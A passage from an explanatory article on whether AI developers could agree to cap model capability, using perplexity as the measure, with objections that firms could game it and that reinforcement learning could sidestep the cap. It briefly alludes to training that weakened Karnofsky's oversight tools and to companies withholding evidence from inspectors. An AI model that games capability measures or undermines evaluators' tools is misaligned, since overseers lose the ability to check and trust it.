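Any such agreement needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

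exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is convenient because developers already calculate it during training and can roughly predict how far it will fall when they use more computing power.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because a developer can take a model that has reached the limit and reward it for completing tasks, which may make it a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. The limit would encourage the kind of training that led Karnofsky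 to doubt his tools.

Other measures might work better, and limits don't have to be perfect to help. Benton thinks even keeping progress at today's pace could be a success. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started to create a standards body where they could negotiate. He warns that an agreement between companies to restrain themselves could break current antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

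They would also have to let someone check their compliance, since suspicion of secret progress would keep the race going. If companies withhold the evidence that inspectors find most useful, as Anthropic did from METR's published assessment, their rivals will largely have to trust that they are complying.
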